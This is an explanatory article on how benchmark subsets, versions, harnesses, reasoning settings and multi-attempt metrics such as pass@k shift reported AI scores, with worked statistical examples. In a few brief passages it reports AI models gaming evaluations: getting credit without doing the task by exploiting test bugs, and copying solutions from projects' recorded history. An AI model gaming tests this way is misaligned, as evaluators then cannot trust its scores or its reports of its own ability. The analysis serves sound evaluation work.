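# How subset, variant and compute choices change reported AI benchmark scores

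## What a reported benchmark score measures

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run each new model on dozens of benchmarks and publish the results when they release it. The headline score is the single figure a developer puts in an announcement, chart or comparison table. Most people who compare models rely on headline scores because running the benchmarks themselves takes money and engineering time.

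The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of engineering and scientific tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic ran the model inside Claude Code, its own coding software, in a stripped-down mode and at the highest reasoning setting. The model attempted each of 66 tasks 15 times, and the score is the average of the 990 results. It measures Fable 5.1 in that particular setup, so it does not by itself show that the Fable 5.1 a customer can pay for does somewhat more than half of such work.

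### The parts of a score

The items (individual questions or tasks) in Terminal-Bench 4.0 lean towards subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs, so a score on it is weak evidence about building web pages, for example. Scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. According to Anthropic, results on earlier versions of Terminal-Bench depended heavily on time limits and machine resources, and version 4.0 has longer limits and, for a few tasks, more memory and processing power. Version 4.0 is also much harder. Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, scored 42.0% on it, compared with the 84.3% that R&D World (2026) listed for version 2.1.

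The grader, which marks the answers, can be a program that looks for a letter, a suite of software tests, or a second language model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, found that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on a four-option multiple-choice test, where blind guessing earns 25%. The model often failed to put its answer in the required form, and the grader gave no credit for those answers. The choice of grader can matter even more when the grader is a language model. Anthropic notes that on DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, changing the grading model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems rank.

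A score also depends on which model was tested, and a product name isn't enough to identify it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but Fable has extra safeguards and is available to everyone, while Anthropic limits Mythos to vetted users. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, five points above Fable. R&D World traced a similar gap in the previous generation to a safety filter that, when triggered, hands the rest of the task to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split for the pair that replaced them in November.

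Even when evaluators test the right model, the connection to it can introduce errors. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes testing an open model, gpt-oss, through an intermediary service. One hosting company never received the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that prompts the model, gives it tools, sets limits and collects answers. A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to act on a computer. For a terminal task, the harness sends the model the task description and a list of available tools. The model replies with a command, and the harness runs it in an isolated computer and sends back the conversation with the output added. This repeats until the model declares the job finished or hits a limit, and then the grader inspects the result. The score depends in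 part on how the harness words the instructions, which tools it provides, and what it discards when the conversation outgrows the model's memory. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. It is less clear how far this applies to newer tests, since Anthropic found that harnesses matter less on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than on earlier versions.

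A score also depends on how repeated attempts are combined. Anthropic's average over 15 attempts estimates pass@1, the average share of items that the model solves in a single attempt. Other scores count an item as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, or if the most common answer among many attempts is correct, and these scores can be far higher.

The last part is test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. Users of current models mostly control it through a reasoning-effort setting, which governs how long the model works before it answers. Anthropic's standard configuration is maximum effort. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". The best effort level can differ between benchmarks, so a column of such scores may not describe the model at any single setting.

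### Distortion

A developer runs a benchmark in a configuration *c* and reports the score *S(c)*. A reader of the headline score assumes a configuration *c′*, usually implicitly, in which the model on sale takes the whole benchmark with one attempt per question and ordinary settings. Distortion is the gap between what a reasonable reader infers from a headline score and what the developer measured. In points, it is *S(c)* − *S(c′)*, the published score minus the score that the reader's assumed configuration would have produced. If someone took Mythos 5.1's 60.9% for the score of the model on general sale, the distortion would be 5.1 points.

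Under this definition, a score can mislead even if nobody lies, and a clear label can remove the distortion without changing the number. The gap can also be negative. Epoch AI found that some hosting companies cut models' answers short, which makes the models look worse than they are. The "reasonable reader" is hard to define, because a specialist who reads every footnote infers less from a number than a newspaper reader does. Much of the dispute over whether best-case scores mislead is about which of these readers to assume.

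Press coverage can omit the configuration behind a score. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an abstract reasoning benchmark, up from 7.8% for its predecessor. Both figures come from OpenAI, which says in a footnote that it ran Astra with its own harness, changing two settings to better match real use. A reader who sees only the two percentages would not know to ask how much of the 92-point rise came from those settings.

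A distorted score can be a sound measurement of something other than what the reader had in mind. Distortion is different from three other problems. The first is training on test items, where the model's training data included the questions or answers. Anthropic says it cannot rule this out for its score on ArXivMath, a set of problems drawn from recent mathematics papers. The second is cheating the grader, where the model gets credit without doing the task, for instance by finding the answers online or exploiting a bug in the test environment. The third is inventing results, which means reporting numbers that no test produced.

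### Noise

Scores also move by luck, and it would be a mistake to blame settings for a difference that chance explains. Suppose a model has probability *p* of getting any one item right. Each item then behaves like a weighted coin toss with variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average over *n* independent items has a standard error of

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

About 95% of the time, the measured score falls within two standard errors of the true score. GPQA Diamond, a widely quoted set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. At a score of 85%, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) = 0.025, or 2.5 points, so the true score is plausibly between roughly 80% and 90%. On a 30-item test, the standard error at 85% is 6.5 points, and each question is worth 3.3 points, so a three-point lead can come from one lucky answer.

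The standard error of the difference between two scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and a gap smaller than about twice that could easily be noise. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and degrees of randomness and got averages from 74% to 80%. At that level, each score has a standard error of about 3 points and the difference has one of about 4.2, so a six-point gap does not show that the settings made a difference. Epoch AI concluded the same, and saw swings of this size even between runs with identical settings.

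The same check applies to OpenAI's launch table. On GPQA Diamond, Astra is first at 96.0%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is next at 95.3%, and Claude Fable 5 is last of six at 92.6%. The gap between first and last is 3.4 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.3, so the formula doesn't support a firm ranking of any of the six. When two models answer the same questions, some of the chance variation cancels, so an item-by-item comparison might reveal a real difference that this rule misses. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA clearly saturated, meaning that the best models now score too close to the ceiling for the test to separate them.

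Repeated attempts complicate the choice of *n*. For the 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the formula gives 1.6 points if *n* is the 990 attempts and 6.1 points if *n* is the 66 tasks. Anthropic reports 1.6 to 2 points across its models, which is consistent with counting attempts. That is a reasonable estimate of how much the score would vary if Anthropic ran the same 66 tasks again. It is too small for predicting how Fable 5.1 would do on 66 new tasks of the same kind, because repeating a task 15 times gives no information about tasks outside the set. The uncertainty for new tasks is somewhere between 1.6 and 6.1 points.

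For Terminal-Bench-Science, a sister benchmark with 70 tasks, Anthropic reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points, roughly double the other benchmark's, from about as many attempts. Anthropic explains that any given model solves two-thirds of those tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set.

The smaller figure applies when comparing two configurations on identical tasks. Mythos 5.1 beat Fable 5.1 by 5.1 points, with a standard error of about 2.5 on the difference. That gap is just above the threshold of two standard errors, so it is probably real. Fable 5.1's lead of 3.5 points over Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, is below the threshold.

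Such checks are rare. *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences, found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons. The checks are also limited, because more items and more attempts reduce noise but not distortion.

### First-party and third-party scores

A first-party score comes from the model's developer, and a third-party score comes from an independent evaluator. The two can differ by more than chance would explain. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Both used the same questions, so the only chance difference would come from variation between runs. Even if Anthropic ran the test only once, the standard error from that variation would be at most about 3.5 points, and the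 10-point gap is nearly three times as large. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often do not publish their prompts or randomness settings.

That is only one old model, which is too little to generalise from. Epoch AI later found that developers' GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports 52.3% for Opus 5, compared with 51.8% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. For Fable 5, Anthropic reports 42.0%, which is lower than the leaderboard's 44.5%.

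The labels are also a limited guide to settings. Some of the scores in Anthropic's document come from third parties. Cursor, which makes coding software, measured the results on its own CursorBench, and Anthropic reprinted them. Independent evaluators often choose demanding settings as well. For its November ranking of the leading models, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compared rivals at their top effort settings.

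### Who relies on the scores

A buyer wants to know how well a model will perform at an acceptable price and speed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74 on the firm's combined index, with 65 points, and reports that each task takes about 44 minutes and costs $26.54. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57, level with GPT-6 Astra, at around 15% of Astra's cost per task. For many buyers, price and speed will matter more than the ranking. In *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the analyst firm Futurum Group warns anyone comparing vendors from OpenAI's launch table to read the footnotes first.

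Investors care less about a model's absolute score than about whether one company is pulling ahead of another, a comparison that requires testing both companies' models with the same settings. Benchmark results have affected funding before. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 contributed to decades of scarce funding, and how a neural network's win on the ImageNet image benchmark in 2012 ended that shortage.

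Forecasters need a measurement method that stays the same over years, so that rising scores reflect better models rather than better harnesses, but they seldom get one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks. Some of those scores come from outside sources, which generally do not use the same harness for different models, even on the same benchmark.

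Regulators need benchmark scores that others can reproduce, because legal duties may depend on them. *Measuring what matters* notes that the European Union's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks".

Safety teams, unlike buyers, need to know the most that a model can do for a determined user. Measuring this requires elicitation, which means choosing prompts, tools and budgets to bring out the model's best performance. Anthropic therefore tests its Mythos 5.1 configuration to measure underlying capability and its Fable 5.1 configuration to measure what ordinary users experience. OpenAI also chose its setup to measure capability when it tested Astra on ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It ran Astra without the production safeguards or the benchmark's six-hour time limit and reported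 a score of 42.4%. This is a sensible way to estimate the danger if the safeguards fail, but the score doesn't show how the launched product behaves, because that product refuses to write such attacks.

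## Scores on subsets and easier versions of a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, has 500 tasks, but OpenAI's score for GPT-5 covered 477 of them. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents Epoch's own runs on 484 tasks, gives these counts. Scores reported for this benchmark therefore use at least four different sets of tasks, and how much that matters depends mostly on why the tasks are missing.

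### Why evaluators leave items out

Some evaluators test on a random sample because running every item would take too much money or time. A random sample gives the right score on average, at the price of extra noise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a case from FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. The service hosting the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 failed so often that Epoch drew 100 problems at random and retried each one until it ran. When an evaluator draws *n* items from a set of *N*, the sample's standard error as an estimate of the whole set is the usual one for *n* items times

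√( (*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1) ).

This factor shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the full set. For 100 problems out of 290, the standard error is at most about 4 points.

Evaluators also leave out items that don't run on their machines. Epoch omits 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks for reasons such as tests that need internet access. These items are not a random sample, so omitting them can bias a score in either direction, even though evaluators don't choose them for their effect on the score.

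Counting failed runs as wrong can also bias a score. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, connection failures affected 8 of the 48 problems, and these were generally counted as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%. That is very unlikely given that it solved only one of the other 40, but the recorded score is still a minimum. Excluding the eight would also have risked bias, since timeouts are probably more common on problems that take a model a long time.

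Evaluators also remove faulty items, such as those with a wrong answer key or a grader that rejects correct solutions. This is supposed to change the score, but whether it makes the score more accurate depends on how the evaluator looked for faults.

Choosing items because a model does well on them always biases the score upwards. In the crudest case, a developer announces only the successes. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced AI solutions to open mathematics problems "a numerator without a denominator", because outsiders don't know how many problems the AI tried. The bias can also arise when each sample is random. Suppose a model would score 75% on 500 tasks, but its developer draws ten random samples of 100 tasks and publishes the best result. Each sample has a standard error of 3.9 points, and the best of ten averages about 1.5 standard errors above the true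 score, so the published score would be around 81%. To avoid this bias, an evaluator has to fix the sample before seeing any results.

### How far missing items can move a score

Suppose a model scores 75% on 477 of 500 tasks. It has solved 358 of them. If it would fail all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set is 358/500, or 71.6%. If it would solve all 23, its score is 381/500, or 76.2%. In general, a score *S* on *m* of *N* items puts the full score between

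*S* × *m*/*N* and *S* × *m*/*N* + (*N* − *m*)/*N*.

The range is as wide as the missing share of the benchmark, here 4.6 points. It is lopsided because a model at 75% has more to lose from 23 failures than it has to gain from 23 successes. The same score on the other sets of tasks leaves less room:

| Tasks scored | Who used this set | Tasks missing | Full-set score, if the model got 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
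| 477 | OpenAI, for GPT-5 | 23 | 71.6% to 76.2% |
| 484 | Epoch AI | 16 | 72.6% to 75.8% |
| 489 | Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 | 73.4% to 75.6% |
| 500 | Anthropic, for later models | 0 | 75% |

These bounds hold whatever the developer's motive was, so a reader can use them without knowing it. A rival that scored 80% on all 500 tasks is ahead even if the first model would have solved every missing task. A rival that scored 75.5% might or might not be ahead, depending on how many of the missing tasks the first model would have solved.

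The extremes are unlikely in practice. Epoch AI checked its own exclusions against the public results of GPT-5 Mini, which scored 59.9% on all 500 tasks and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. At least one model in the same set of public runs had solved 11 of the 16, so they are not unusually hard. This is not direct evidence about the 23 tasks OpenAI dropped. But even the worst case for those, a loss of 3.4 points, is less than two standard errors on a 500-task benchmark and much too small to explain most of the gaps that people argue about.

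A developer can also report a score on a much smaller part of a benchmark without misleading anyone. For GPT-6 Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access. It named the subset in the table and compared Astra's 72.6% with Claude Opus 5's 70.2% on the same subset.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a subset too. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and edits the code. It succeeds if the edited code passes the tests that came with the real fix, which are hidden from the model, and doesn't break anything that worked before.

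But programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The test passes only if the code gives a warning with an exact wording, but the task description mentions neither the warning nor its wording, so a model could handle the reported problem sensibly and still fail.

OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer saw a serious problem. It then built a 500-task subset from the remaining tasks, including as many of the longest ones as possible and choosing the rest at random. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the subset.

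Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty despite the screening. They checked by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid.

The estimate in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is higher. OpenAI took 138 tasks that o3, one of its older reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description doesn't specify, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description doesn't mention. For example, one task describes a single bug, but its tests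 come from a fix for three bugs. A further 5.1% had other faults.

Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from judgement, since reviewers can disagree about how much a programmer should infer from a project's conventions. Brand and Denain note that a more lenient standard would put their figure near 5%.

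If all 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer who had never seen the real fixes would score at most 83.6%, and the record was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points. In one of them, the tests require a parameter, edit_only, that isn't in the description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

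OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies to draw out what they remembered. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. So faulty tests were lowering scores while memorisation was raising them, sometimes on the same tasks, and a gain of a point or two could simply reflect more exposure to the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and told other developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI now labels Verified as flawed. In October it launched a wider programme of benchmark audits, announced in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026).

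In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation to use SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review had found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers had found 249. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' recorded history.

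### When removing faulty items makes a score better

Deleting the 82 bad tasks from SWE-bench Verified can raise a model's score considerably, but it's not obvious that the new score is closer to the truth. Suppose a model solved 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%. If it failed all 82 bad tasks, its score on the remaining 418 would be 95.7%. If it solved 31 of the 82 from memory, its new score would be 369/418, or 88.3%.

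Deleting an item raises a model's score if the model failed it and lowers the score if the model passed it. OpenAI looked for faults among the tasks that o3 had trouble with. This search finds tests that reject correct work, but it will mostly miss tests that accept bad work, because the model passes those tasks. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers decided that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The figure from the AI-assisted review was 4.1%. Removing only the tasks with overly strict tests would leave these tasks in place and raise scores too much.

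Removing faulty items makes a score more accurate if reviewers judge each item without regard to how the tested model did on it, and look as hard for undeserved passes as for undeserved failures. The 2024 screening met the first condition, since the developers who reviewed the items rated descriptions and tests rather than any model's results. It was weaker on the second because, although reviewers could note that a test was easy to game, the main questions were about unclear descriptions and tests that unfairly rejected solutions.

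Every model also needs a new score on the items that remain. Epoch fell slightly short of this in January 2026, when it corrected the wording of a FrontierMath problem and reran only the models that had scored above 10% on that tier. This was reasonable, since weaker models would probably have failed the problem anyway, but it meant that only the stronger models could benefit from the correction. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) suggests a rule for its newer benchmark of open problems that leaves little room for favouritism because it is based on dates. If someone solves a problem before a new model's training data ends, Epoch can drop that problem and compare all models on the rest.

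Outsiders can't apply any of this to the two coding benchmarks yet because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI published its overall findings but no list of the tasks it considers broken. Ganhotra wants developers to report a second score whenever part of a benchmark is known to be cleaner than the rest. That seems right, because the gap between the two scores would show, for instance, how much of a model's total comes from tasks it should not have been able to solve.

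### Difficulty mix

A subset can consist entirely of sound items and still give a different score, because it has a different share of easy ones. If a benchmark has several levels of difficulty, the overall score is

*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …,

where each *w* is a level's share of the items and each *p* is the model's success rate at that level. Suppose a model solves 40% of easy items and 5% of hard ones. On a benchmark with 60% easy items, it scores 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 5 = 26%. On one with 30% easy items, it scores 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 5 = 15.5%. The model is the same in both cases.

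A different mix of easy and hard items can even reverse a ranking. A better model that solves 45% of the easy items and 8% of the hard ones scores 19.1% on the harder benchmark, below the weaker model's 26% on the easier one.

SWE-bench Verified leans towards easy tasks. The developers who screened it estimated that 196 of its 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 (9%) would take more than an hour. By the same kind of estimate, 22% of tasks in the original benchmark would take more than an hour. Brand and Denain link this to the screening, because tasks with a clear description and an unambiguous fix tend to be small. A high score on Verified is therefore fairly weak evidence of how well a model would handle larger and vaguer jobs.

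GPT-4o's score may have jumped from 16% to 33.2% because OpenAI removed impossible tasks, or only because it removed hard ones. Comparing success rates within each level of difficulty can distinguish these explanations. If a subset only has a larger share of easy tasks, the overall score rises but the rate at each level stays the same. OpenAI found roughly that pattern for SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset whose creators had selected tasks to make the benchmark easier. On Verified, success rates also rose within the levels, most clearly in the two easiest, which have the most tasks. This is good evidence that the filter removed impossible tasks, though some of the jump may still have come from the easier mix, as OpenAI acknowledges.

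### Versions that share a family name

Readers often see only a benchmark's family name, which can cover very different tests. In August 2024, the best system on the original SWE-bench solved 20% of tasks, and the best on SWE-bench Lite solved 43%. SWE-bench Pro is a different set of tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes it as harder and notes that it covers four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified covers only Python.

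Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic fields, comes in several forms. About one question in seven includes an image, and a text-only score leaves those out. If a model gets 40% on the text-only questions, its full score could be anywhere between about 34% and 48%, depending on how it does on the image questions. A model that cannot read images would fail nearly all of them, so its full score would be close to 34%. Faulty questions also affect scores. On an edition with repaired questions and answers, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average.

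The version "with tools" has the same questions, but a model may typically search the web and run programs, so the exam measures how well it can look things up as well as what it knows and can work out. OpenAI lists only scores with tools in its launch table for GPT-6 Astra, where Astra has 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 has 65.0%. Neither score is comparable with one from a model that worked without tools.

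The same table has two rows for ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the established version and 39% on an edition that OpenAI built from flaws from the previous three months. OpenAI made the new edition because models may have seen the older flaws in training. That may not explain the whole 61-point drop, because the new edition has only 20 flaws, which gives a standard error of about 11 points, and some of them may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. A limit on the number of steps can also lower scores. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% when held back by this limit and 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits.

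Scores on FrontierMath vary even more. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest of the four original tiers, but 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that no mathematician had solved as of August 2026. To solve one, a model must supply a proof that a computer can check. Astra solved two, then three more in further attempts with larger budgets. Epoch AI reports those later results separately and says they are not part of the score.

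### The revision of FrontierMath

Epoch released the first FrontierMath problems in November 2024, when leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The first three tiers run from very hard undergraduate problems to early research, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Tier 4 followed in July 2025 with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each spending some weeks on a small research project and turning the result into a question with a checkable answer.

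OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and can see part of it, so it is useful to compare scores on the problems it can see with scores on the rest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-back problems (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%) at least once. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they show no sign that access helped.

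Epoch AI greatly underestimated how many FrontierMath problems had errors. A second review of a random sample had suggested about 1 in 20. Later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be on the safe side. OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, henry writes, and Epoch began an audit. It used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to check them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

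The final count was higher still. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes of 12 June 2026. In the first three tiers, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7. Altogether, it corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%), and 338 remained in the benchmark.

Tier 4 now has 43 problems. Two are public examples, so scores normally cover the other 41, and each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra, which corresponds to 40 of 41 problems. For Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's table lists 87.8% and henry lists 90.2%, a difference of one problem. Astra also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch has since declared Tier 4 saturated.

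### Why scores from two versions do not form one trend line

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch and 97.6% fourteen months later. The two scores come from different tests, so the increase reflects improvements in both the models and the problems.

Repairing the faulty problems could by itself have raised scores. If all 19 faulty problems on the old Tier 4 gave no credit for correct mathematics, a perfect mathematician could have earned points on only 31 of the 50 problems, or 62%. This is the extreme case, since some corrections may not have changed the answer. Under that assumption, a model that solves 90% of sound problems would have scored roughly 56% on the old version and 90% on the repaired one, a gain of 34 points without any change to the model.

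The same repair makes little difference to a weak model's score. A score of 5% on the old version corresponds to about 8% on sound problems. The overall rise over the past fourteen months therefore looks much the same, since 8% to 97.6% is nearly as steep as 5% to 97.6%. A chart of these scores is misleading in the middle, where a strong model tested in May 2026 sits next to one tested in July. Adding a fixed number of points cannot convert old scores into new ones, because the correction depends on how good the model is.

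Combining scores from two versions of a benchmark can also hide progress. The record on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% in February 2026, when OpenAI told developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. By July, the best models had reached 80.3% on Pro. A chart that combined both versions under the label "SWE-bench" would show a nearly flat line over those five months, although scores on Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

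Scores on the same version of a benchmark are not always comparable. In November 2025, Epoch allowed models ten times as much text per FrontierMath problem but reran only some recent, strong models. SWE-bench's maintainers warn that results from the first and second generations of their standard test software may not be comparable. The set of problems can also differ, which Epoch gives as one possible reason its FrontierMath results for o3 differed from OpenAI's.

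To connect two versions of a benchmark, evaluators need to run the same models on both. GPT-4o, for example, scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified, and Claude Fable 5 has scores on versions 2.1 and 4.0 of Terminal-Bench. But one model gives only one point of comparison, and the FrontierMath example shows why that isn't enough. Evaluators need several models, from weak to strong, to see how the gap between versions changes with model ability. Without them, a chart should end one line at the revision and start another.

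## Scores that count several attempts

A language model generates text partly at random, so it can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. An evaluator who collects several answers to each question has to decide how to combine them. For the same model and questions, that decision can change a score from 50% to 83% or 17%.

### The five metrics

| Metric | What counts as solving an item | What a user needs to get this performance |
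|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single attempt is correct (evaluators often average over several attempts) | The model |
| pass@k | At least one of *k* attempts is correct | *k* times the computation, and someone or something that can recognise the right answer |
| cons@k | The most common of *k* answers is correct | *k* times the computation, and answers short enough to compare |
| best-of-n | A selector picks one of *n* attempts without seeing the answer key, and that attempt is correct | *n* times the computation, and the selector |
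| pass^k | All *k* attempts are correct | Nothing extra, since the metric describes how often the model succeeds *k* times in a row |

Evaluators need an answer key to calculate any of these scores, but only pass@k uses the key to choose among the answers. Users rarely have a key. With cons@k and best-of-n, the system chooses one answer before anyone marks it, so a user can get the same performance by paying for more computation.

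Suppose a model solves half the items on a benchmark with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and its attempts are independent. Its pass@1 is 50%. On a hard item, all ten attempts fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so at least one succeeds 65% of the time. On an easy item, at least one of ten succeeds almost always. Pass@10 is the average of 65% and 100%, about 83%. Pass^10 requires all ten attempts to succeed, which happens 35% of the time on an easy item and almost never on a hard one, so the score is about 17%.

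A reader can't work out these figures from pass@1 alone. A model with a 0.5 probability of solving each item on each attempt would also have a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 would be 99.9% and its pass^10 would be 0.1%.

The result of majority voting, which cons@k measures, depends on whether the wrong answers are the same or different. The right answer gets about 90% of the votes on the easy items and wins, but it gets only about 10% on the hard ones. If the wrong attempts at a hard item all give the same answer, perhaps because the question contains a trap, that answer wins and the overall score stays at 50%. But if they are spread evenly over 90 different answers, each gets about 1% of the votes, and the right answer can win with 10%. With 64 votes, it wins on about 88% of the hard items, which raises the overall score to 94%. Ten votes are too few to pick out the right answer reliably,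 because it often gets only one vote or none.

| Metric | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 50% | 83% | 99.9% |
| cons@k, wrong answers scattered | 50% | 63% | 94% |
| cons@k, one wrong answer dominates | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| pass^k | 50% | 17% | 0.1% |

Best-of-n has no row because its score depends on the selector. A perfect selector would reach the pass@k figures, and a random one would stay at 50%. A selector that rates plausible mistakes above correct answers could do worse than random.

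Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that, as the number of votes grows, the score exponentially approaches the share of items on which the model's single most likely answer is correct. More votes therefore eventually stop helping, and on some items they lower the score. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time, a single attempt scores 30% on average, but a vote over many attempts scores close to 0%.

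### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to make ten attempts at each item and count the items with at least one success. Kulal and colleagues did it this way in 2019, when they used pass@k to evaluate generated programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex, pointed out that this can be very noisy. They instead generated a larger number *n* of answers per item, counted the correct ones, *c*, and averaged this quantity over the items:

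1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the chance that *k* answers drawn at random from the *n* are all wrong. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. For Codex, *n* was 200 and *k* went up to 100.

Suppose an evaluator makes 20 attempts at one of the hard items above and 2 succeed. C(18, 10) is 43,758 and C(20, 10) is 184,756, so the formula estimates pass@10 as 1 − 0.24, or 76%. The true value is 65%, and the formula's estimates average 65% over many such items. A simpler method is to take the observed success rate, 2 in 20, and calculate 1 − 0.9¹⁰. This gives the true value here only because the observed rate happens to equal the true rate. On other hard items the number of successes will be 0, 1, 3 or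 4, and over many such items the simpler method averages about 57%, eight points too low.

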